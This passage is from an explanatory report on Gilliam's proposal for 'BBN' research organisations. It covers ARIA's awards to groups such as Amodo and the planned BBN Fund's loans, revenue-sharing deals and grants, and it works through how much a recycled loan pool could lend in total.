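Amodo started without outside investment and did the work for some of its first contracts in a founder's living room. It is also an Activation Partner, which ARIA brought in to make equipment for other people's research. Shah reports that by February 2026 it was supporting 32 teams with ARIA funding. He says its custom hardware saved researchers on a robot hand project 6 to 12 months. If Amodo's total includes money for this role, some of it pays for a service to ARIA's other researchers that a university would not normally compete to provide. The total is good evidence that ARIA finds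 such a contractor useful, but weaker evidence that BBNs can beat universities at winning research grants.

Gilliam warns readers not to take any one ranking too seriously, because award data are "lumpier than reality". One large contract can move an organisation up several places in the year it is signed, even if the work lasts much longer. He also decides which organisations count as BBNs. The definition depends partly on how ambitious a group is, so someone else might produce a different list.

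ARIA is also an unusually easy customer for a new organisation. Its programme directors can make multimillion-pound awards to groups that barely exist. A postdoctoral researcher who applies for a grant can tick a box to take the money as a new, independent organisation, and so avoid the university's administrators. Gilliam concludes that ARIA has "resoundingly verified" both the demand for BBNs and the supply of founders. That goes too far, since nearly all the evidence of demand comes from one agency with exceptionally flexible rules. In the same post he mentions that some BBNs say they win US National Science Foundation (NSF) grants less often than they did at universities.

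Little of the total can be credited to Gilliam. ARIA named Amodo as a partner the week before his essay came out, and he says the agency was not trying to test his idea. He says he and Renaissance Philanthropy had "a hand in unlocking" more than $10 million for BBNs, but does not list the deals.

### The BBN Fund

In the same post, Gilliam announced that he and Janelle Tam would found the BBN Fund at Renaissance Philanthropy. Tam had been head of programmes at Convergent Research, and before that ran a programme at the startup investor Y Combinator that advised young companies on raising money. They wanted to do for BBNs what Convergent Research does for FROs, and set out to raise $10 million from donors.

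The fund would provide money in three forms, including loans for short-term costs. A BBN that wins a contract often has to pay for salaries, equipment and rent months before the customer pays. The fund would lend at little or no interest, without collateral, and lend the money to someone else once it was repaid.

Gilliam's example is a fund that gets back about 80 per cent of what it lends within 18 months. He says it could create about five times as many BBNs as it could by giving the money away. Here is how that would work with $1 million, if every loan took the full 18 months:

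| Round | Years after the first loan | Amount lent | Total lent so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| 2 | 1.5 | $800,000 | $1,800,000 |
| 3 | 3 | $640,000 | $2,440,000 |
| 4 | 4.5 | $512,000 | $2,952,000 |
| 5 | 6 | $409,600 | $3,361,600 |

Each round is 80 per cent of the one before, so the total lent approaches $1 million ÷ (1 − 0.8), or $5 million. The fifth round, six years in, brings the total to about $3.4 million. The fund would need 15 years to pass $4.5 million. These sums leave out the cost of running the fund.

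A lot depends on the repayment rate. At 60 per cent, the limit falls from $5 million to $2.5 million. Gilliam lists the rate among the questions the fund would answer, but he expects it to be high because many applicants will already have a contract in prospect. These are also the founders most likely to manage without a loan, so a fund that lent only to them might get its money back and change very little. A donor who would otherwise have made a grant of the same size would still gain from any repayment.

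The second form is a revenue-sharing agreement, in which the fund pays a BBN now and takes a percentage of its revenue later. The two sides would negotiate the percentage and which revenue counts. Payments might begin after 18 months and stop after eight years, or once the fund had received five times what it put in. Gilliam hopes to show private investors that some BBNs are worth backing for profit. This is in some tension with his warning about ordinary contractors, because an investor who takes a share of revenue will usually want that revenue to grow.

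Grants with no set task would make up a minority of the spending. Gilliam thinks a BBN that gets about 20 per cent of its budget this way can be roughly twice as ambitious technically. This is his impression from talking to founders, and the effect would be hard to measure. Still, these grants are the most direct protection against drifting into routine work, since they let a group do research that no customer has ordered.

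He and Tam would also spend their own time on introductions and practical help. For example, many scientists with doctorates have never met anyone who runs a contract research company, so the fund would find them mentors who have run one. Some founders have considered selling data from their instruments to commodity traders, and the fund might find them brokers.

Gilliam estimated that, beyond its basic costs, the fund could help start or expand about five BBNs for each extra $1 million, or $200,000 per BBN. In October 2024 he had thought many BBNs would need a starting grant in the low millions, so he seems to have become more optimistic about how cheaply they can begin. He wants dozens of new teams a year within five years. He also wants the fund to be 100 times as efficient as the NSF and the NIH, which by his estimate spend $50 billion a year and get about four Nobel Prizes. The fund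 would therefore aim for one prize per $125 million, compared with one per $12.5 billion for the agencies. In a footnote he says the real goals are more complicated.

### His position in late 2026

In December 2025, Gilliam's staff profile at Renaissance Philanthropy listed him as an Associate who contributed to the organisation's Big if True Science accelerator, which helps people design ambitious research programmes. It also listed him as still a Fellow at the Good Science Project. In February 2026, Renaissance Philanthropy's page on the Launchpad listed him as both the Launchpad's Programme Manager and its Programme Lead. These titles are compatible if "Associate" is his rank at Renaissance Philanthropy and the other two describe his role on one project.

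The BBN Fund was still a plan when he announced it in January 2026. That May, it was not among the twelve funds and programmes on Renaissance Philanthropy's *Funds* page, nor did it appear in the headlines the organisation published between 24 March and 18 May. In a press release that month, the parent organisation reported raising $268 million for its own programmes and funds in two years (Renaissance Philanthropy, 2026). By early December 2026, there seems to have been no public news of money for the BBN Fund, a launch or a new post for Gilliam, though he and Tam may still have been raising money privately.

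The Launchpad's partnership was still in place in early December 2026, when ARIA's *Activation Partners* page listed fourteen partners, including Amodo and Renaissance Philanthropy, and described Renaissance Philanthropy as still supporting the development of FRCs. Gilliam probably still runs that work, but the page does not name him, and the last dated statement that he was leading it is Shah's, from 17 February.
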